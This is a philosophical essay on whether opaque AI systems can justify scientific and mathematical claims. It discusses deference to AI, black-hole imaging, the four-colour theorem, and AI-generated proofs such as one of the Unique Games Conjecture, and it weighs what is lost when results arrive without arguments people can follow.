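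Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much when she requires people who take responsibility for an AI system to fully understand how it works. Peters thinks it is enough that they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents do not fully understand why a three-year-old does what he does, and his brain is more complicated than any AI model, but they are still responsible if he damages something. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, so if full understanding were necessary, they could not take responsibility for their own conclusions, which Peters considers absurd. He adds that Koskinen's view could let AI companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody is responsible for a product that nobody understands.

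The example of the child is less helpful than it looks, because parents who pay for a broken window are not vouching for what their son says about how it broke. Koskinen is looking for someone who can vouch for a result, which differs from being liable for the damage if it is wrong. Peters's point about researchers is stronger, because it explains why science has outside checks. Peer review, replication and reporting rules all exist partly because people are bad at seeing their own errors. Developers and independent auditors can put similar checks on AI models, though Peters admits that current ones may be less thorough than those for scientists.

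Jakob Ortmann reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *Of opaque oracles*, he uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists rely on the model without trusting anyone to know everything it learned in training. They need good empirical evidence that it is reliable for their purpose, and they need to trust the researchers who tested it. The people who assessed the CASP entries can answer for their part of the work as well as any other scientists can.

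This is a good answer to Koskinen where the tests are good. Trust has moved from the people who understand an instrument to the people who test it, who may or may not be honest and careful. But AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable example. Few other networks have faced a long-running blind contest with measured answers, and Ortmann's subtitle is about AI in science generally. AlphaFold2 shows that opacity need not be a problem, but not that scientists will have such tests wherever they want to use a network.

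### When the evidence comes from somewhere else

Koskinen does not object to opaque AI if scientists use it only to find ideas and then justify them in some other way. Duede has defended this use at length, using the old philosophical distinction between discovering a claim and justifying it. If an experiment confirms a chemist's idea, it does not matter whether the idea came from a dream.

His first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however someone pulls the string about. Some of these come from the geometry of the space around the knot, while another, the signature σ, comes from algebra. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, far too often for chance, so there was probably a connection. They then measured which inputs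 affected the predictions most, and found that three mattered much more than the others. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, which they called the slope. Their first guess at a formula turned out to be wrong for some specially constructed knots, but they corrected it and proved that there is a constant *c* such that, for every knot of the relevant kind,

|2σ − slope| < *c* × volume / *r*³

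The volume here is the volume of the space around the knot, and *r* measures how narrow that space gets. The network does not appear in the proof, so a mathematician who distrusts AI can check every line.

The other example concerns aftershocks. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues divided the ground around large earthquakes into blocks five kilometres across and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock within a year. Given one block that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network rates the first as the more likely 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the standard theory and 50% for guessing. They then compared the network's output with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all of the pattern in its predictions. Duede argues that geophysicists can now judge an improved theory on its own merits, without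 knowing whether the network used those quantities.

A further result supports his point about justification but makes the network look less necessary. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple formula with two adjustable numbers did as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. They could show this without first working out what the network had learned.

Duede's distinction does not help with AlphaFold as most biologists use it. Terwilliger and colleagues would like them to treat a predicted structure as a hypothesis, but many users take the structure as the answer they wanted and do not follow it with a proof or experiment.

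### How much should one person defer?

Someone who uses an AI's output directly has to decide what to do if it conflicts with her own judgement. Lange (2025) discusses two policies in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. She could let the AI's verdict replace her own reasons whenever the AI is known to be more reliable, or she could treat the verdict as one strong reason among others, which is the policy Lange prefers.

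The case for replacement is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, that an AI model does so 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23% of all cases, made up of 19% where the AI is right and 4% where the doctor is right. If she always defers to the AI, her accuracy will rise from 80% to 95%. Overruling it will improve on that only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does so.

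Lange's conditions for withholding deference are best understood as ways to find those cases. The doctor should defer unless the question lies outside the area where people have tested the model, the model has shown a bias or repeated errors, another source about as reliable disagrees with it, or she knows something the model probably did not use, such as a patient's remark that is not in the medical record.

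Opacity makes some of these conditions hard to apply. The doctor may know which data went into the model but not how it used them, so she can't always tell whether it has already accounted for her doubts. Lange worries that, because the model is so often right, people will assume it has. He also thinks that doctors who always defer will lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. By his standards, few current AI systems would easily qualify for such deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical trials.

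### Independent checks in astronomy

Doboszewski and Elder set out similar conditions for a whole field in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They begin with an easier case, a search for asteroids in old pictures from the Hubble space telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which scientists used to train a network. The network then picked out 2,487 more possible trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. They could discard the rest, almost a third, without knowing how the network worked.

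Black holes are a harder case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into something like one Earth-sized telescope with most of its surface missing. Very different images fit the same data, so researchers need extra assumptions to fill the gaps. In 2019 they gained confidence in the bright ring around the black hole M87* because several methods with different assumptions all produced it. They did not trust the bright spots on the ring, because their positions varied from method to method. The work is slow, and an image from the 2021 observations appeared only in 2025. Neural networks could speed it up.

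Doboszewski and Elder would accept such networks even if nobody can interpret them. They ask that the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities and that researchers keep track of likely biases. Researchers should also show that the network is reliable on objects astronomers have already studied by other means. They could then use it to monitor the same black holes from year to year. If they want to use it on something new, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

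They also found that the most worrying opacity in the field came from conventional simulations, not AI. Astronomers had compared simulations of the gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with 11 facts from observation. Every simulation failed to match at least one, and the astronomers could not tell whether the physics, the measurements or the computing was at fault. Supporters of the continuity view can fairly say that a well-checked network would be less of a problem than these simulations, even though people wrote all of the simulations' equations.

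### When there is no independent check

PRIMO, a machine-learning method, learned from 30,720 simulated pictures of black holes which fine details tend to accompany which coarse structures. In 2023 its developers used it to make a picture of the black hole M87* about twice as sharp as the earlier one, from the same observations. PRIMO doesn't use a deep neural network, so people can follow its method more easily than they could follow one. But the extra sharpness goes beyond what the telescopes could resolve, so no other method can confirm it from those data.

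Some evidence supports PRIMO. It could reconstruct simulated black holes whose spins differed from the one in its training pictures, and a version trained on random blobs also produced good images, though less efficiently. But people already knew the answers in these tests. Agreement with the 2019 picture would also be weak evidence, because the developers relied partly on the 2019 results when they chose the size of the simulated black holes. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that nobody should treat the finer details as reliable, though they may be useful as tentative predictions of what a better telescope will see. The developers themselves published a blurred version of the image alongside the sharp one.

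None of the sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek list can fully make up for a missing check. A good track record covers other cases, and experts may have no more idea than anyone else what the answer should look like. Networks that agree may share the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Scientists who extend a theory to new conditions can also be wrong, as Le Verrier was about Vulcan, but they can say which laws they assume still hold, and others can look for evidence about those laws. PRIMO's users can do this too, since its pictures come from simulations with known physics. Users of a network that learned directly from measurements may be able to say only that it has done well elsewhere.

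A proposed radio telescope in orbit could eventually show whether PRIMO's details are right. AlphaFold makes some predictions about proteins that no laboratory can yet measure. For these, biologists have the program's confidence score, which people have tested only on other proteins.

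## What is lost when a claim comes without an argument people can follow?

In 1879 the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Two mathematicians used a computer to prove in the 1970s that Kempe's conclusion was true. Kempe would therefore have been right if he had announced the answer without reasons, as an opaque AI model does, but his faulty argument was worth much more because other people could use it.

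### What Kempe's mistake was good for

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Draw a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours. A map of *V* countries has at most 3*V* − 6 such lines. Each line has two ends, so the average number of neighbours is at most

2(3*V* − 6)/*V* = 6 − 12/*V*

This is less than 6, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. If that country is removed, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then only had to show that one of the four could be made available for the missing country.

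This is easy if the country has three neighbours. Suppose it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Start at the red neighbour and follow the chain of red and green countries connected to it. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red. If it does, the chain and the missing country form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the ring then frees blue.

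When a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes made two colour swaps at once. Heawood drew a map on which one swap spoils the other, and readers could try the swaps themselves instead of taking his word for it. Because he could point to the faulty step, he could keep the rest of the argument, which he used to prove that five colours are always enough. The counting also carried over to other surfaces. On a doughnut, the average number of neighbours is at most six, so some country has six or fewer, and seven colours are enough.

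AI-written proofs can be useful in the same ways. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers from OpenAI. The company's own review had missed these mistakes, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof in which the tool had found an error. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found a different error that invalidated it. The tool would have had nothing to check if the AI had stated only that the conjecture was true.

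People have also begun to reuse parts of AI proofs. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, calls a proof "a store of methods" and gives an example. One of OpenAI's papers shows that certain circuits with three layers of logic gates need very many gates to solve a particular problem. Xie used a lemma (a smaller result that helps prove the main one) from that paper to derive a lower limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. A lemma may also remain valid when the proof around it fails, as Kempe's swaps did.

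### Two models that disagree

An answer without reasons may still be good enough to act on if its source has done well in tests. But two reliable sources can disagree. Suppose that two AI models predict whether a chemical will poison fish. Each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent:

| Model A | Model B | Share of chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.25% |
| Right | Wrong | 4.75% |
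| Wrong | Right | 4.75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.25% |

The models disagree about 9.5% of the chemicals, and each is right in half of those cases. When they disagree, a regulator who has only their answers can do no better than toss a coin, so she would be right about 95% of all the chemicals, which is no better than using one model. Having a second model does let her identify the doubtful cases, and when the two agree, they are wrong only about once in 360.

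Now suppose that the models' answers come with reasons. Model A lists similar chemicals that kill fish, while Model B's reason is that this one breaks down within an hour in sunlight. She can test that by putting a dish of the chemical under a lamp, and she can ask whether factories release it at night. If the reasons help her choose correctly in 80% of the disagreements, her overall accuracy rises to 90.25% + 0.8 × 9.5%, or about 97.9%. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answers, but that matters less here because she can test the claim about sunlight wherever it came from.

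She could also break the tie without reasons, by comparing how confident the models are. If Model A is 99% confident that the chemical is poisonous, Model B is 70% confident that it is harmless, and both figures are accurate, Model A is right about 98% of the time. But in an interview that Schliesser discusses, Tao complains that AI tools don't rate their own confidence accurately. She could instead add a third model of the same quality and go with the majority. If all three make independent errors, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, which is better than she managed with reasons.

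Voting can fail because AI models often learn from much the same data. If a mistake in a standard database leads every model to the wrong answer on 3% of the chemicals, adding more votes will not raise the accuracy above 97%. A chemist who can explain the mistake can provide better evidence than any number of models that agree.

### Knowing more than one can tell

People often can't give reasons for what they know either. Polanyi, the philosopher whom Cheng cites on this point, called it tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve pushes her upright again. To stay balanced while leaning at an angle θ at speed *v*, she has to follow a curve of radius

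*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ)

A cyclist riding at four metres per second and leaning 5 degrees turns with a radius of about 19 metres. At twice the speed and the same lean, the radius is about 75 metres. Cyclists follow the rule relating speed, lean and radius without being able to state it, and Polanyi pointed out that learning the formula would not teach anyone to ride.

People who insist on stated reasons may throw away good judgement. *Limits to Legibility* (Jan Kulveit, 2022) illustrates this danger with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Like AlphaZero, it combines a search with a neural network. The search is easy to present as an argument because it consists of board positions, but the network's estimate of a position depends on a huge number of earlier games. AlphaGo's developers could make it pick out a few continuations that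 agree with the network's estimate. These might convince spectators, but they would still have only a superficial idea of why the program played as it did.

Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. They may reach a conclusion through trained intuition and then find an argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, the experts may sensibly keep the conclusion, which never depended on the argument. Or they may give up a sound judgement because they defended it badly. A Go master who played only the moves he could justify best would become a much weaker player.

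His alternative is to say where an intuition comes from. Someone might doubt that a popular system for organising tasks would help a friend, but be unable to say why. Instead of quoting a few weak studies, she can explain that her impression is based on about a hundred people she has met on courses, and that similar impressions have been right more than half the time. This is sensible advice, but it amounts to describing the intuition's training data and test record, just as people can for an opaque AI model.

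Shared training makes human judgement easier to question. Polanyi described a medical student who at first sees only ribs and blotches in a chest X-ray. After a few weeks of listening to specialists discuss such pictures, the student begins to see the scars and signs of disease too. A radiologist can therefore point at a shadow and a colleague can disagree, even if neither can define what they are looking for. People also know from experience when human judgement tends to fail, for example at the end of a night shift, but they have no such familiarity with a neural network's mistakes.

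But radiologists who trained together may share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Developers can run a network on a million pictures, or switch off parts of it and see what changes, which nobody can do to a radiologist. People are easier to question by talking to them, while networks are easier to study by experiment. I would not describe this as a difference between having reasons and lacking them.

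### Do right answers have to be hard to read?

Developers might avoid some of these problems by training models to show their reasoning clearly, though this can limit the models' accuracy. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied language models that wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. They then trained a smaller model to judge solutions, and rewarded the larger one for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. People with little time could check these solutions more accurately, but the larger model's accuracy improved less than when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

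In 2025 Arun Jose reported a similar pattern in more capable models. Reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer, often produced notes that neither people nor other AI models could follow, though their final answers were readable. When he made the models use only the readable parts of their notes, they got far fewer answers right. But when he had a model attempt the same question repeatedly, the attempts with more readable notes were no less accurate, so models may not need unreadable notes to be accurate.

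The trade-off is most serious if the same text has to be used both to find the answer and to explain it. Mathematicians have long separated the two jobs, working an idea out on a blackboard in a form that may mean nothing to anyone else and writing a readable proof later. In 2026 people and AI models began to divide the work this way too.

### A proof that nobody can read through

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by extending Kempe's approach. Instead of a single country with up to five neighbours, they used a long list of arrangements of countries, at least one of which would have to appear in any smallest map that needed five colours. They then used a computer to show that none of them could appear. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, put the number of cases at 1,834 and the computing time at more than a month.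 Nobody has yet found a proof of the theorem that people can check without a computer.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof changed what mathematics is. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs, but later he just announces results he says are too long to explain, and the Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on Appel and Haken's computer was much like this. People who accept the four-colour theorem have to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Because that is a claim about equipment, he concluded that they know the theorem only as they know the result of an experiment.

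Duede and Davey reject this conclusion, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may rely on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning. She doesn't test her memory first, and her paper will not contain the premise that it is reliable. The justification for the lemma is the reasoning she remembers. Burge held that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. At any moment they could in principle say which case it was checking and how. If they had learned that the machine was faulty, they would have had to withdraw their claim, just as the mathematician would if she found she had misremembered.

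A neural network would not support the theorem in this way. Duede and Davey imagine one that has learned to tell whether a graph, a set of dots and lines like Kempe's, needs more than four colours. It has never made a mistake, and it classes all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as passing. Nobody knows what procedure it used, so it has not carried out anyone's reasoning. Duede and Davey accept its record as good evidence but deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge. They say the same of a human genius whose reasoning nobody can follow, so their objection applies to people as well as machines.

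They propose attaching a proof-checker whose workings people understand to an opaque network. The network produces the proof, and the checker verifies each step. They argue that people can then know the theorem as securely as Appel and Haken did, even though no one can follow the whole proof.

This seems right about whether people can know the theorem, but it applies less well to the other uses of an argument. Mathematicians could use a certified billion-step proof to establish further theorems, but they might find no technique in it like Kempe's swaps. Appel and Haken's program was also easier to learn from than Duede and Davey's comparison suggests, because people knew the strategy before they ran it. With an AI-generated proof, people may have to discover even the strategy afterwards.

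### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is about how hard it can be to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara must each choose 0, 1 or 2. Ben's number must be one more than Anna's, Clara's one more than Ben's, and Anna's one more than Clara's, with 0 following 2. If Anna chooses 0, Ben must choose 1 and Clara 2, which also satisfies the last rule. If the last rule instead requires Anna and Clara to choose the same number, they can satisfy any two of the rules but not all three. Games like this are called "unique" because, under each rule, one person's number determines the other's. Anyone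 can quickly find out whether any choice of numbers satisfies all the rules by following them from one person to the next.

Things are different if even the best choice might break a few rules. The conjecture implies that, with enough numbers to choose from, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice satisfies 99% of the rules from games in which no choice satisfies even 1%. This means a fast method for telling them apart would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that experts believe have none. The conjecture also implies limits on practical approximation. For example, a method from the 1990s divides people between two rooms and is guaranteed to separate at least 87.8% as many quarrelling pairs as the best possible division. If the conjecture is true, any better guarantee would be NP-hard to achieve.

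OpenAI's proof comes with a version for Lean, a proof-checker. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, explains that such programs let people break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and recombine them, confident that each is correct. Yet Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. So people had a machine-checkable proof of the theorem before anyone could explain why it was true.

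Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, but she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. It cited earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component achieved, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She could already see that the proof used a completely new code (a way of writing a message so that a reader can detect errors), which she called "alien craziness". She suspected there might be a proof with a more natural code, but she also thought people had much to learn from this one.

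Researchers have begun to put the new idea into words. According to Xie, who had AI systems examine 38 groups of papers from the release, the proof adds random noise to the code that rarely affects an honest answer but exposes a large class of simpler, linear alternatives. This lets the proof use an existing theorem unchanged, apparently one that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved in 2018 as a step toward a weaker version of the conjecture. So even the part that Moshkovitz found alien is connected to mathematics that people know.

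Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. On October 18 Gasarch still wrote that most of the papers in the release were hard to read, even for experts. He expected that people would come to understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this would take time.

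Even with a Lean certificate, people need to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, though not the steps of the proof. Gasarch points out that Lean could be checking a different theorem from the one its users intended. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formula that makes no sense in ordinary mathematics may be a true statement there. The formal proof may also use a different argument from the written one. The theorem would still be proved, but the paper would be a poor guide to why the formal proof works.

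*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that a reliable source can pass information on, but that people have knowledge only if they understand the grounds for it. On this account, it is questionable whether anyone knew the Unique Games theorem at this stage. That seems too strict. It is more natural to say that specialists knew in October that the conjecture was true but did not yet know why. Hila also held that language models only transmit information whose basis people have already established, which the proof contradicts. But Hila's underlying worry, that reliable answers give people less reason to understand things for themselves, does not depend on that claim.

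### How quickly can people catch up?

Other AI proofs have been easier to understand. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected if any single link fails has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. According to Georgia Tech's *The cycle double cover conjecture* (2026), people had written several accounts of the proof by early September, and a speaker presented it in a seminar of less than an hour. The proof is short, which must have made it easier to explain.

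The Komlós conjecture is a better test, because its first proof was highly technical. The conjecture is that the arrows in any collection, each of length at most 1, can be given plus or minus signs so that every coordinate of their total lies between −*C* and *C*, where *C* is a fixed number that doesn't depend on how many arrows or dimensions there are. For example, adding the arrows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.6, 1.8), but changing the sign of the third gives (0.4, 0.2).

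In *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly*, Hollom (2026) describes what happened in the thirty days after an AI system found a proof. Other researchers improved the limit, simplified the argument and published several explanations of it. Two of these researchers, Karingula and Lovett, found a proof that needs none of the advanced machinery. Hollom explains a version of their proof three times, in increasing detail.

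The main idea can be explained briefly with a cloud of dust inside a box, whose centre of mass starts at zero. For each arrow in turn, we move some of the dust so that the centre shifts by exactly plus or minus that arrow, keeping all the dust inside the box. After the last arrow, the centre is the signed total. Since the dust is all inside the box, its centre is too, so the total is no larger than the box allows. The hard part is arranging the dust beforehand so that there is always enough of it to move.

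The simpler proof gives a weaker result. The first AI proof established the conjecture with *C* = 3√(2π), about 7.5, whereas Hollom's readable version has *C* = 18√3, about 31. This trade-off is much like the one Kirchner and his colleagues found, except that mathematicians can keep both proofs, using the technical one when they need the better constant and teaching the other.

In a new paper in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described a way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Before publishing, the three researchers checked the ideas carefully, then simplified and clarified them.

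Much of the paper's value comes from their clarification. The best earlier method that did not rely on chance was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store, so the improvement makes little practical difference. Computer scientists mainly learn that the extra factor is unnecessary and get an idea of how to avoid it, but they can get that idea only if they can follow the proof.

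Proofs by people can also take a long time to absorb. Researchers completed the proof of that weaker version of the Unique Games Conjecture in 2018 by combining several long papers. Boaz Barak's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) mentions a two-part series of talks to explain it to a reading group. Barak had co-written one of the papers, so his listeners could ask someone who had helped to find the proof. Moshkovitz, by contrast, could ask Astra, which could summarise the paper but may not have had any record of how another model came up with the code.

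Tao thinks mathematicians lose something when they miss the search for a solution, because someone who spends years on a problem learns which tools fail and how different areas of mathematics are connected, even if she never solves it. Schliesser adds that answers without steps people can follow are fragile. Somebody very skilled has to check them, and checking becomes harder as people understand less of the surrounding mathematics. He expected that machines built to check the answers would need maintenance and would be opaque themselves.

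Events since Schliesser wrote this in March have weakened his point about checking. People understand how Lean works, and using it to find a gap in a proof doesn't require knowledge of the surrounding mathematics. But it can check only what someone has translated into its language. Of the 38 groups of results that Xie examined, 19 had a formal version of the main result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues". Schliesser's point about understanding still stands, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid without explaining why anyone would try it.

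### Which other fields could do the same?

In all these cases, as in Duede's knot example, people could judge the product of an opaque process on its own merits. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because a proof contains everything needed to judge it. In an empirical science, people can follow an argument and still need observations to find out whether its premises are true. The reasoning behind radical mastectomy was wrong, even though generations of surgeons could follow it.

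Drug discovery comes fairly close. In 2020, researchers at MIT used a neural network to pick out molecules that might kill bacteria. One of them, which they named halicin, cleared a drug-resistant infection in mice. The network's output included no explanation, but halicin has a known formula, so any suitable laboratory can make and test it. The researchers also studied how it works and found evidence that it interferes with the way bacteria maintain an electrical difference across their membranes. Because halicin exists independently of the network, they could study it just as biologists studied metformin.

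People can test a new alloy, a chip design or a short formula for where aftershocks will occur, and perhaps later work out why it works. They can also test AlphaFold's prediction for a single protein by measuring the protein's shape, but any general principle behind the predictions remains inside the network.

A claim without an argument is much harder to check when the model produces only a prediction about a particular case. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 20% chance of a stroke within five years. There is nothing further to study, and waiting would hardly test the prediction, since a 20% chance is compatible with either outcome. Her doctor can look at how often similar patients had strokes, but that only checks the model's record. To dispute the number for this patient, the doctor would need to know what it was based on.

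Researchers could try to extract a readable theory from such a model, as mathematicians are now doing with the Unique Games proof. They may not always find one that is both short and accurate. Even in mathematics, the four-colour theorem still has no proof that a person could check by hand, half a century after Appel and Haken proved it.
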